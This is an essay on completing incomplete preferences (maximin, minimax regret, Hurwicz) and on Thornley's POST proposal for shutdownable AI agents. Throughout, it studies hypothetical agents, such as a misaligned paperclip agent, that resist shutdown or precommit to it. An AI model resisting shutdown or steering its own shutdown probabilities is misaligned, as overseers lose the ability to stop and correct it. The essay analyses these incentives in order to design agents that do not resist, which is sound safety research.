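# Completing incomplete preferences with maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz rules, and what happens to shutdown neutrality

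## Preference gaps, sets of utilities and the shutdown proposal

Expected utility theory, the standard version of decision theory, assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent has incomplete preferences if neither is true for at least one pair of options. Economists have studied such agents since the 1960s, mostly with indecisive people and divided committees in mind. More recently, the philosopher Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving artificial agents incomplete preferences so that they won't resist shutdown.

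Decision theorists have several rules for how an agent with incomplete preferences can choose between options it doesn't rank. Maximin picks the option whose worst score is highest, minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest, and the Hurwicz rule picks the option with the highest weighted average of its worst and best scores. Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on certain pairs staying unranked, so it matters whether these rules rank them.

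### Two ways to lack a preference

"Preference" here means a pattern of behaviour. Thornley says an agent prefers option X to option Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y. It lacks a preference between them if and only if it would choose stochastically, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. Other writers suppose that an agent without a preference keeps whatever it already has, but Thornley points out that some sets of options contain no obvious status quo.

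His everyday example uses three ice creams: pistachio (X), mint (Y) and mint with chocolate chips (Y⁺). When the shop has only pistachio and mint, the customer picks between them at random. When it has only pistachio and mint choc chip, the customer again picks at random. When it has only mint and mint choc chip, the customer always takes mint choc chip. So the customer prefers Y⁺ to Y but has no preference between X and either of them.

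This differs from indifference. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* illustrates indifference with two identical envelopes, each holding three dollar bills. Nobody cares which envelope they get, but adding a dollar to either one makes everybody prefer it. Indifference is a lack of preference that any improvement or worsening, however slight, turns into a preference. A preference gap is a lack of preference that survives at least one such change. The ice cream customer has a preference gap between pistachio and mint because adding chips improves the mint but doesn't make the customer prefer it to pistachio.

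Most human preference gaps are limited in size. If the shop added raisins to the mint, for example, Thornley would take the pistachio every time. But the definition doesn't require a limit, and the gaps in his shutdown proposal have none.

No single real-valued utility function can represent the trio if a higher number means "preferred" and an equal number means "no preference". The first two days require $u(X)=u(Y)$ and $u(X)=u(Y^+)$, so $u(Y)=u(Y^+)$, but Wednesday requires $u(Y^+)>u(Y)$.

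A looser reading works only in some cases. On this reading, the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its utility is higher by more than some threshold $t$. This fits three flavours if pistachio's utility is midway between those of the two mints. It fails if the shop sells three grades of mint, each preferred to the one below and none ranked against pistachio. The top and bottom grades would have to differ in utility by more than $2t$, which is impossible if both are within $t$ of pistachio.

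### Representing the gaps with a set of utilities

What does work is to use several utility functions at once. Suppose the customer has one taste for richness and another for freshness, with these (invented) scores:

| Flavour | Richness, $u_1$ | Freshness, $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pistachio (X) | 8 | 2 |
| Mint (Y) | 3 | 6 |
| Mint choc chip (Y⁺) | 4 | 7 |

A set of utility functions that represents an agent's preferences by unanimity is called a utility set. The customer weakly prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the table ranks it at least as high, and strictly prefers it when at least one function also ranks it higher. Both functions rank mint choc chip above mint, so the customer prefers mint choc chip. The functions disagree about pistachio and mint, and also about pistachio and mint choc chip, so the customer has a preference gap between pistachio and mint.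 If the raisin version scores 1 on both functions, both rank pistachio higher, so the customer prefers pistachio to the raisin version and there is no gap between them.

Economists took some time to arrive at this representation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory, called the completeness axiom "very dubious" and mentioned the idea of a utility with several components, but did not develop it. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness. He found the axiom hard to accept as a description of real people, and even as a standard of rationality. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) explains that Aumann looked for a single function $u$ such that $u(x)>u(y)$ whenever the agent prefers $x$ to $y$.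 In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

Nobody can recover an agent's preferences from a function of Aumann's kind, because one option can score higher than another without the agent preferring it. Adding the two columns of the table gives such a function, with 11 for mint choc chip, 10 for pistachio and 9 for mint. This respects the customer's preference for mint choc chip over mint, but it also ranks pistachio between the two, and the customer has neither of the preferences this implies. Counting richness double changes the totals to 15, 18 and 12, which puts pistachio first. Both sums respect all the customer's preferences, yet they disagree about whether pistachio beats mint choc chip. This is why, as McCarthy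 and colleagues describe it, interest moved on to sets of functions, which keep all the information.

The central result about such sets concerns lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a preference relation over lotteries has a representation by a utility set when it satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility theory other than completeness. As Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, restates the result, there is then a set $U$ of utility functions such that, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

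$$p \succsim q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \mathrm{EU}_u(p) \ge \mathrm{EU}_u(q) \ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

The left side means that the agent weakly prefers $p$ to $q$, and $\mathrm{EU}_u(p)$ is the expected value of $u$ under $p$. The axioms are these:

- Weak preference is reflexive and transitive.
- Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes how they compare (independence).
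- If $p_n \succsim q_n$ all the way along two converging sequences of lotteries, the same holds for their limits (continuity).

Conversely, any relation that the formula defines satisfies these axioms. If $U$ contains only one function, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

A coin flip between pistachio and mint choc chip has expected richness $0.5\cdot 8+0.5\cdot 4=6$ and expected freshness $0.5\cdot 2+0.5\cdot 7=4.5$. Plain mint has richness 3 and freshness 6, so the two functions rank the flip and plain mint in opposite orders. The customer therefore has a preference gap between them, even though mint choc chip is better than plain mint on both counts.

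Dubra and colleagues worked with outcomes that form a compact metric space. Every finite list of outcomes meets this condition, so the theorem applies to worked examples with a handful of outcomes. They left open whether the representation exists for lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from an arbitrary collection of outcomes. Leonetti showed that it does when the collection is finite or countably infinite, but that it can fail when the collection is uncountable. The set of utility functions is unique only in a qualified sense. In particular, each function can be rescaled without changing the preferences given by unanimity, although rescaling can change the results of other rules.

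The functions can stand for different things. Leonetti mentions an agent unsure of its own future tastes, a group whose members each have a utility function, and a car buyer comparing price, safety and style. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) distinguish two reasons for allowing incompleteness. People may be unable to rank some alternatives, or they may have complete preferences that an observer can identify only in part. I think these reasons call for different attitudes to a rule that fills the gaps.

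A rule for completing preferences can be right or wrong only if the agent already has a complete ranking for it to match. If the agent is truly undecided between two options, the rule adds a preference that the agent did not have.

### Why unanimity leaves choices open

Suppose the shop has all three flavours. The customer prefers mint choc chip to plain mint, so plain mint is ruled out. Pistachio and mint choc chip both remain, because the customer prefers neither to the other. An option is undominated when the agent prefers no other available option to it.

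In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok (2018) hold that an agent sure of only some of its rankings should at least never choose an option when it surely prefers another on the menu. Thornley's Maximality adds that the agent chooses stochastically among the undominated options.

Many options can be undominated. If an option alone scores highest on even one function in the utility set, it is undominated, because no rival scores at least as high on that function. So if the set has ten functions and a different option alone scores highest on each, at least ten options are undominated, however badly each scores on the other nine functions.

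People might want a secondary rule to narrow this down for three reasons. The first is to get a definite choice, for example because a user expects the same answer to the same question twice. The second is computational, since most optimisation methods maximise one number, while a utility set gives a list of numbers for each option. A rule such as maximin reduces that list to a single number. The third is usefulness, which arises as a concern within the shutdown proposal itself.

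A rule that ranked every pair of options and kept every preference the agent already had would produce a completion of the agent's preferences. Nishimura and Ok point out that without the second requirement, ranking all options as equally good would count as a completion of any preferences. By Szpilrajn's theorem, every reflexive and transitive relation has a transitive completion. There are usually many, as the two sums of the ice cream scores showed, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another.

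### The shutdown problem and POST

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as creating artificial agents that (1) shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. This is difficult because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on.

He traces the difficulty to completeness. A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Suppose the agent prefers a long trajectory in which it makes $2 to a long one in which it makes $1. If it is indifferent between some short trajectory and the $1 trajectory, it must prefer the $2 trajectory to the short one. If it is instead indifferent between the short trajectory and the $2 trajectory, it must prefer the short one to the $1 trajectory. So an agent with complete preferences can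 lack a preference between the short trajectory and at most one of the long ones, even if there are a hundred long ones, each better than the last. Its preferences in all the other comparisons give it a possible motive to delay shutdown or to bring it about.

Thornley's remedy is a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, which makes it useful. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, however much either one is improved. To train agents to satisfy POST, he proposes giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length, so that they learn to vary the length at random.

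### From trajectories to lotteries

Capable agents will choose between lotteries over trajectories rather than choosing trajectories directly, and POST alone determines little about those choices. For example, one action might lead to length 1 with probability 0.6 and length 2 with probability 0.4, while another leads to the same lengths with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Thornley calls these same-length lotteries because they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths.

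Thornley argues that competent agents will only face choices of this kind. An agent that gave some length probability zero and updated by conditioning could never again give that length positive probability, whatever it observed. Resisting shutdown and allowing it are then also same-length lotteries, with the probabilities shifted. POST permits preferences between same-length lotteries, so it doesn't by itself rule out a preference for resisting. Thornley therefore derives, from POST and some further conditions, a principle he calls Neutrality: roughly, the agent never makes a sacrifice to shift probability between lengths.

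Neutrality leaves some ordinary choices open, which can make an agent less useful. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent compares trajectories of the same length and prefers those that leave more money in its user's account. It can Exploit, which adds $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second, or Invest, which adds nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Whichever it picks, shutdown comes after one timestep with probability 0.01 and after two with probability 0.99. Exploit leaves more money if shutdown comes after one timestep ($1 rather than $0), but Invest leaves more if it comes after two ($3 rather than $1). Neither option is at least as good at both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't apply, and an agent that chose at random would sometimes miss a nearly certain gain.

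Thornley closes this gap with his own rule, which adds the expected utilities at each length and ignores how probable the lengths are. If a dollar counts the same at both lengths, Invest scores higher, 3 to 2. He remarks that agents of this kind have complete preferences in deployment. This is consistent with POST because the rule ranks only same-length lotteries and leaves trajectories of different lengths unranked.

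The older rules have no such restriction. Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule use whatever scores the utility functions in the set assign, so they may rank a short trajectory against a long one if those scores differ. The argument about the $1 and $2 trajectories shows that any rule that fills every preference gap must make the agent favour some lengths over others in some comparisons. It doesn't show whether the agent would give anything up to get the length it favours, which could depend on the rule and on the functions in the set.

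## Two tests of shutdown neutrality

"Neutral about shutdown" can mean that an agent doesn't favour long trajectories over short ones, or that it never gives anything up to get a long one. An agent could pass the second test and fail the first, so a rule that fills preference gaps might preserve only one kind of neutrality.

- **The gap test** is about comparing trajectories. An agent passes if it lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths, and still lacks one after an improvement to either of them.
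- **The cost test** is about what the agent will pay. An agent passes if it never accepts a loss of utility, given each trajectory length, in order to change the probabilities of those lengths.

Suppose two lotteries, X and Y, leave the same lengths possible, and an agent likes X at least as much as Y given each length and more given at least one. If the agent passes the cost test, it always chooses X over Y. Thornley's Neutrality, stated precisely, is the same condition.

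### Allow and Resist

Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips because its training went wrong. It knows that people want to shut it down. If it allows this, it makes one paperclip at the first timestep. If it resists, it makes none then, because resisting uses up resources, but it probably survives to the second timestep. In either case, it makes two paperclips at the second timestep if it reaches it.

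| | Length 1: probability | Length 1: total | Length 2: probability | Length 2: total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total of paperclips picks Resist, which yields $0.1\cdot 0+0.9\cdot 2=1.8$, over the alternative, which yields $0.9\cdot 1+0.1\cdot 3=1.2$. Resisting moves 0.8 of the probability to a length that is worth two more paperclips, a gain of 1.6, so this agent would resist whenever doing so used up fewer than 1.6 paperclips.

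A neutral agent picks Allow because it gets one paperclip rather than none given length 1, and three rather than two given length 2. Resisting leaves it with one paperclip fewer at either length and otherwise changes only the probability of each length.

An agent can pass the gap test and still fail the cost test. For example, an agent might have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one, but rank same-length lotteries by their expected number of paperclips. This agent satisfies POST and passes the gap test, but it fails the cost test because it picks Resist.

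### No complete ranking passes the gap test

The argument about the $1 and $2 trajectories also applies to the gap test. Let S be a short trajectory, L a long one, and S⁺ an improved version of S. If a complete and transitive ranking places neither S nor L above the other, they tie, so S⁺ ranks above L and the agent fails the test.

If the agent already had a preference between S and L, it fails the test immediately. The proof doesn't depend on expected utility or any particular rule, so it applies to every transitive completion, provided the agent prefers some trajectory to another of the same length, which any useful agent does.

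In an earlier paper, Thornley proves a version of this for lotteries, which he calls the Second Theorem, and shows how many preferences it requires an agent to have. In his example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short trajectory or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer within each length. Of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, the agent can lack a preference between the two in at most 6.

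John Wentworth makes a parallel point in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, but he defines "no preference" differently, as the agent being unwilling to trade either option for the other. Expected utility maximisers have no preferential gaps in that sense either, so the difficulty doesn't depend on Thornley's definition in terms of random choice.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2015) proved theorems on whether such preferences lead to resistance in expected utility maximisers. As Thornley summarises them, these agents often have incentives to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button. His own theorems cover a wider class of agents and give conditions under which they will act on those incentives. His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. If the agent prefers what would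 follow from an unpressed button, it reliably tries to prevent the press. The proof relies on a condition called Better Chances, which holds that an agent prefers X to Y exactly when it also prefers a higher probability of X and a lower probability of Y. According to his Third Theorem, any agent that is even minimally patient, in that it sometimes accepts less utility now for more later, will in some cases sacrifice utility at an earlier timestep to manipulate the button at a later one.

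Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much the First Theorem shows about agents that someone has asked to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on would go badly, so an agent might come to prefer shutdown. Thornley's theorem also assumes that agents are indifferent to attempts to manipulate the button in themselves, but an agent that cares about human wishes wouldn't be indifferent between honouring a request and defying it. This is a fair objection to the claim that most agents with complete preferences would resist. It doesn't apply to the paperclip agent, which has no interest in human wishes, and POST is meant for agents like that.

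### A complete ranking can pass the cost test

The cost test applies only to same-length lotteries, and a complete ranking of those can pass it. Write $u_i(X)$ for the expected utility of lottery X on the condition that shutdown comes at length $i$, and suppose the agent values X at

$$V(X)=f\big(u_1(X),\,u_2(X),\,\dots,\,u_n(X)\big),$$

where $f$ is strictly increasing in every one of its inputs and stays the same whatever the probabilities of the lengths. If X is at least as good as Y given every length and better given one, then $V(X)>V(Y)$, so the agent chooses X. And since $V$ gives each lottery a single number, the ranking is complete and transitive.

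The simplest such function is a sum, which gives Allow $1+3=4$ and Resist $0+2=2$. A sum that gives length 1 ten times the weight gives Allow 13 and Resist 2. Thornley's rule for making neutral agents useful, Neutrality+, is a sum of this kind.

The expected total of paperclips doesn't qualify, although it too rises with every $u_i$. Its weights are the probabilities of the lengths, which are 0.9 and 0.1 for Allow but 0.1 and 0.9 for Resist. The agent can therefore raise its score by changing the weights, and it accepts a loss to do so when it resists.

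It is also not enough for $f$ to ignore the probabilities if it isn't strictly increasing. Suppose $f$ counts only the utility given length 1. Then Allow, which yields one paperclip given length 1 and three given length 2, ties with an option that yields one and two. An agent that breaks ties at random would sometimes choose the worse option and get one fewer paperclip given length 2.

A ranking can even fail the gap test badly and still pass the cost test. Suppose trajectories can last only one or two timesteps. The agent ranks lotteries certain to last two timesteps highest, lotteries that might last one or two next, and lotteries certain to last one lowest. Within each group, it ranks by the sum. This agent would choose a long trajectory with no paperclips over a short one with a million. But Allow and Resist are both in the middle group, so it compares their sums and picks Allow.

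Such an agent prefers a long trajectory to a short one, yet it doesn't care whether its chance of the long one is 0.1 or 0.9. This violates Better Chances, which Thornley regards as a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. An agent that satisfies POST can ignore the same probabilities without violating Better Chances, because it has no preference between the two trajectories.

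An agent with completed preferences may or may not give something up to avoid shutdown, depending on whether its ranking is sensitive to the probabilities of the lengths and to every loss.

### From POST to Neutrality

Thornley gets from POST to Neutrality in two steps. The first step extends POST from trajectories to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. He calls this condition POSL. He thinks developers could train for it directly, but he also derives it from POST and three further conditions.

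One test, Negative Dominance, comes from Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). If an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. When two lotteries have no trajectory lengths in common, POST rules out any preference between an outcome of one and an outcome of the other, so the agent can't prefer either lottery.

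Lotteries that share some lengths but not all are harder. The other two conditions deal with them:

- **Acyclicity:** the agent's preferences never run in a circle.
- **Non-Arbitrariness:** if the agent has any preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths, it prefers one option to another whenever the first gives a preferred trajectory with high enough probability and never gives a dispreferred one.

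Thornley shows that the two conflict if the agent has any such preferences. The example below has three equally likely states of the world and assumes, for simplicity, that a probability of two thirds is high enough. Each entry gives the money made and the length of the trajectory.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
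| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

In states 1 and 2, options A and B have the same length and A makes more money. In state 3 their lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. By Non-Arbitrariness it prefers A to B. The same reasoning makes it prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, which completes a cycle. The agent therefore has no preferences between lotteries that share only some of their lengths. With more states, the argument also works for higher thresholds.

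Negative Dominance can conflict with the standard theory of utility sets. Lederman imagines a consumer who has a preference gap between keeping their current fruit and each of two trades: giving up two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. A fair coin flip between the trades has an expected gain of one apple and one orange. If one utility function is the number of apples and another is the number of oranges, both rank the flip above keeping the current fruit, although the consumer prefers neither trade to keeping it. Lederman proves that, given enough incompleteness over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance is incompatible with the Independence axiom, which the standard representations satisfy. Thornley's neutral agents violate Independence in any case.

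The second step from POST to Neutrality uses a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick your free flavour, and you lack a preference between any of the flavours on it. The seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Thornley claims that you would always decline, whether you are indifferent between the flavours or have a preferential gap between them.

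Let X be a lottery over $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and Y a lottery over $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent lacks a preference between any two of the $X_i$, weakly prefers each $X_i$ to the matching $Y_i$, and strictly prefers at least one, then it prefers X to Y.

Thornley gives two reasons to expect this of competent agents. First, violating it looks incoherent. Suppose an agent can choose a flavour directly on Mondays but must use the wheel on Tuesdays. If it violates the condition, it would be willing to leave the flavour to the wheel on Monday and then pay to bias the wheel on Tuesday. Second, training would discourage violations. A user doesn't mind if a robot that fetches coffee picks at random between two identical cups, but does mind if it spends the user's money bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand cup more often, and training would penalise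 that.

To derive neutrality, we split each lottery by length, so that $X_1$ is what X gives given shutdown at the shortest possible length, and so on. By POSL, the agent lacks a preference between any two of the $X_i$. If X is at least as good as Y given every length and better given at least one, then the agent prefers X by the condition on costly shifts.

Thorstad compares the argument to a well-known mistake, reasoning that you shouldn't pay your taxes because you'd rather not have paid whether or not you go to jail. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case in which you can pay $10 to protect your car's windshield. He replies that the reasoning fails there because you would rather pay and have an intact windshield than not pay and have a smashed one. The paperclip agent has no matching preference for a long trajectory over a short one. I think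 this answers the charge of bad reasoning, but not Thorstad's other complaint, that longer trajectories are often better for the user and a neutral agent won't pursue them.

To conclude from Neutrality that an agent never resists shutdown, Thornley also needs the premise that resisting leaves the agent with fewer resources for its goal. He argues that this is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power, though he allows for some exceptions.

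### When some lengths are impossible

The argument assumes that resisting and allowing shutdown are same-length lotteries. Thornley again argues for this on the grounds that an agent could never recover from assigning probability zero to a possible length. He adds that if such an agent bets in line with its probabilities, it would bet everything it has against that length for no gain.

This is a good reason not to be certain about shutdown, but it applies to an agent's real probabilities. A system that plans using a short list of likely outcomes might in effect treat the others as impossible when it chooses, even if it would revise the list later.

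A tiny change in probability can then determine whether the agent ever resists. Suppose the paperclip agent is certain that Allow leads to length 1, while Resist leaves both lengths possible. The lotteries now share only one length, so by POSL the agent has no preference and sometimes resists. If Allow leaves even a 0.0001 chance of length 2, with the same totals as before, Neutrality applies again and the agent never resists.

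If each option is certain to lead to a different length, POST itself makes the agent choose at random. Thorstad describes a game that lasts two timesteps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. A neutral agent keeps randomising between the two lengths no matter how many coins it could collect in the longer game.

An agent whose preference gaps have been filled by a rule could do something worse than choose at random. The agent that ranks lotteries first by length and then by paperclips passes the cost test, but if it were certain that allowing shutdown meant length 1, it would resist shutdown every time, however many paperclips it had to give up.

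## Choosing and scaling the set of utilities

A secondary rule such as maximin works on the scores that a set of utility functions gives to each option, so somebody has to choose the set first. Two sets are natural choices for an agent that satisfies POST, and the comparison between Allow and Resist depends on which one is used, even under unanimity alone.

### Two sets for the paperclip agent

The functions in a bonus set agree within each trajectory length and differ in the bonus they give to one length over another. For the paperclip agent, write $c(t)$ for the number of paperclips in trajectory $t$, and let

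$$u_d(t)=\begin{cases} c(t) & \text{if } t \text{ has length 1}\\ c(t)+d & \text{if } t \text{ has length 2.}\end{cases}$$

The set contains one such function for every real number $d$. When two trajectories have the same length, the bonus cancels out and every function scores the one with more paperclips higher. When their lengths differ, the longer one scores higher if $d$ is high enough and lower if $d$ is low enough. The agent therefore has a preference gap between trajectories of different lengths, however many paperclips are added to either, as POST requires.

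If $d$ ranged only from −10 to 10, every function would rank a long trajectory with 11 paperclips above a short one with none, and the agent would violate POST. A limited range works only if it extends past the largest possible difference in paperclips in both directions. An unlimited range is a problem for rules that use worst scores, because any lottery that might last two timesteps then has scores with no lower bound.

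The expected utilities of the two lotteries are

$$\mathrm{EU}_d(\text{Allow})=0.9\cdot 1+0.1\,(3+d)=1.2+0.1d,$$

$$\mathrm{EU}_d(\text{Resist})=0.1\cdot 0+0.9\,(2+d)=1.8+0.9d.$$

Resist and Allow score equally at $d=-0.75$. Resist scores higher whenever the bonus is larger than this, and Allow scores higher whenever it is smaller, so unanimity does not rank them. Under Maximality, the agent then chooses between them at random and sometimes resists. It passes the gap test but fails the cost test.

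This happens because each score is the expected number of paperclips plus $d$ times the probability of length 2. If two lotteries differ at all in that probability, extreme values of $d$ will rank them in opposite orders. The bonus set therefore ranks two lotteries only when they give each length the same probability.

The length-by-length set has one function per trajectory length, and each gives a lottery's expected utility given shutdown at that length. Allow scores (1, 3) and Resist scores (0, 2). Allow scores higher on both functions, so unanimity ranks it above Resist, as Neutrality requires.

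The reverse is true of Exploit and Invest. Both leave a 0.99 chance of length 2, so their ranking under the bonus set depends on expected dollars, and Invest ranks higher, 2.97 to 1. Under the length-by-length set, Exploit scores (1, 1) and Invest scores (0, 3), so unanimity doesn't rank either above the other.

| Pair | Bonus set | Length-by-length set |
|---|---|---|
| Allow and Resist | No preference | Allow |
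| Exploit and Invest | Invest | No preference |

With the length-by-length set, unanimity should apply only to same-length lotteries and leave all other pairs unranked. A lottery that is certain to last two timesteps has no expected utility given length 1, so the first function gives it no score. If we instead compared two lotteries on whatever lengths they share, the six options A to F from the argument for POSL would form a cycle again.

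### Why no set of expected utilities ranks Allow higher

A function in the bonus set scores trajectories, and a lottery's score is the average of those scores weighted by their probabilities. A function in the length-by-length set scores lotteries directly. For length 2, with $p_X(t)$ for the probability of trajectory $t$ under lottery X, the score is

$$u_2(X)=\frac{\sum_{t \text{ of length 2}} p_X(t)\,c(t)}{\text{probability of length 2 under } X}.$$

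Dividing by the probability of a length makes the agent ignore how likely that length is. It also makes the agent violate the Independence axiom, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery can reverse the agent's preference between the two. Thornley shows this with three lotteries, X, Y and Z. The table gives the expected number of paperclips at each length.

| Lottery | Length 1: probability | Length 1: paperclips | Length 2: probability | Length 2: paperclips |
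|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Z | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Half X, half Z | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.83 |
| Half Y, half Z | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.78 |

X and Y tie on length 1, and X is better on length 2, so a neutral agent prefers X. After each is mixed with Z, the lotteries still tie on length 1, but Y's mixture is better on length 2, so the agent prefers it. The division causes this reversal. X rarely lasts two timesteps, so it contributes only a sixth of its mixture's probability of length 2, with six paperclips, and Z contributes the rest. Y contributes four ninths of its mixture's probability of length 2, with five paperclips.

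No set of expected utility functions can produce such a reversal. The bonus set scores X at $2.0+0.2d$ and Y at $4.2+0.8d$, a difference of $2.2+0.6d$. Mixing both with Z halves the difference to $1.1+0.3d$, which has the same sign as the original difference for every $d$. The same holds for any function that averages over trajectories. Using vectors as scores doesn't help either, because McCarthy and colleagues note that a preference relation over lotteries must satisfy Independence even to be represented by expected scores that are vectors rather than single numbers.

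Neutrality alone implies both of the neutral agent's preferences in this example. So if an agent passes the cost test on lotteries like these, its preferences can't come from unanimity among expected utilities, whatever the utilities are.

Because of the violation, the agent's preferences can change when it learns something. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets Z or a choice between X and Y. The agent takes X if it gets the choice, but before the toss it would rather commit to Y, which uses up one paperclip in the long trajectory and raises the chance of reaching length 2 from 0.2 to 0.8. It would like to arrange in advance for a kind of resistance to shutdown that it would later reject. Thornley accepts that neutral agents can do this, but replies that binding themselves will use up resources, and that the way that uses the fewest will probably be one that people notice.

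The choice of set therefore determines how much the agent's decision depends on the secondary rule. On the length-by-length set, unanimity already favours Allow and the rule only has to preserve that preference, whereas on the bonus set, whether the agent allows shutdown depends entirely on the rule.

### How far preferences determine the set

Many different sets of functions represent the same preferences. Leonetti gives the exact extent of this freedom for expected utilities over countably many outcomes, and McCarthy and colleagues prove a similar result in a more abstract setting. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when each, together with the constant functions, generates the same closed convex cone. The cone contains everything that the following steps can produce:

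- multiplying a function by a positive number
- adding a constant to a function
- adding functions together
- taking the limit of a sequence of functions made in these ways

Adding a function from the cone to the set, or removing one that the others generate, does not change any preference. The largest representing set is the whole cone, which contains every expected utility function that scores one option at least as high as another whenever the agent weakly prefers the first.

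Such changes can still alter what a secondary rule picks. In the ice cream example, pistachio has 8 for richness and 2 for freshness, and mint choc chip has 4 and 7. Maximin picks mint choc chip because its worst score is 4 and pistachio's is 2. Adding a third function that scores richness on a scale one tenth the size doesn't change the customer's preferences, because it gives the same ranking as the original richness function. But the worst scores become 0.8 for pistachio and 0.4 for mint choc chip, so maximin now picks pistachio.

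In the length-by-length set, the utility function for each length can be rescaled separately. Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness, when it compares lotteries certain to have the same length, so each length has a utility function that is unique up to a positive multiple and an added constant. Within length 1, we can compare the size of the step from one paperclip to two with that of the step from two to three, but we can't yet compare the size of a step at length 1 with that of a step at length 2.

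Adding 5 to the utility of every long trajectory, but no short one, has different effects in the two sets. In the bonus set, it turns one function into another whose $d$ is higher by 5 and which ranks some lotteries differently. In the length-by-length set, it only moves the zero point of the second function and changes no comparison made with that function.

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, describes a similar freedom for agents who are unsure about the state of the world. In his model, each option gives a consequence in every state, and the choice of option doesn't affect how likely the states are. He shows that adding a different constant to the utilities in each state doesn't change the agent's preferences. To fix the numbers, he picks a worst and a best consequence and treats them as having utilities of 0 and 1 in every state. But he calls this kind of assignment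 "ultimately arbitrary and untestable". An agent that cares twice as much about what happens in one state behaves just like one that thinks the state is twice as likely relative to the others.

### What each rule has to compare

Two utility functions have comparable units when a gain of one point on the first counts as much as a gain of one point on the second. They have comparable levels when a score of, say, 5 is equally good on both. The rules differ in which kind of comparability they require.

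| Rule | Adding a constant to one function | Rescaling one function | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No effect | No effect | Nothing |
| Keeping every option that scores highest on some function | No effect | No effect | Nothing |
| Sum | No effect | Can change the choice | Units |
| Minimax regret | No effect | Can change the choice | Units |
| Maximin | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | Units and levels |
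| Hurwicz rule | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | Units and levels |

Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change how a sum of utilities ranks the options, because every option gains the same amount. It doesn't change regret either, because the best available score rises by the same amount as the others, so each option's shortfall stays the same.

Rescaling one of the utilities can change which option minimax regret picks. Between pistachio and mint choc chip, the customer's largest shortfall is 5 points of freshness with pistachio and 4 points of richness with mint choc chip, so the rule picks mint choc chip. Doubling the richness scores raises mint choc chip's shortfall to 8, and the rule then picks pistachio.

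Maximin compares levels and never adds or subtracts scores, so its choice would stay the same if every function were changed by the same increasing formula. An expected utility function, however, allows only rescaling and the addition of a constant. If two functions have overlapping ranges of scores, these changes preserve every comparison of levels between them only when both functions get the same scale and the same constant, so fixing the levels fixes the units too.

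Economists met this problem when they tried to combine the utilities of different people. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1976) consider a planner who knows everybody's utility function and wants to rank the alternatives for society. They use social welfare functionals, which Amartya Sen developed from Kenneth Arrow's work, and compare five sets of axioms that differ mainly in what information the planner has. Their later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, treats some of these axioms as filters on the information that may count.

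Trajectory lengths are closely analogous to the people in a social planner's problem. A planner who adds up utilities needs to know whether one person gains more than another loses, but not which of them is better off. A planner who wants to help the worst-off person has to know who that is. Similarly, summing over lengths only requires comparing the agent's gain at one length with its loss at another, whereas applying maximin requires identifying the length at which the agent does worst.

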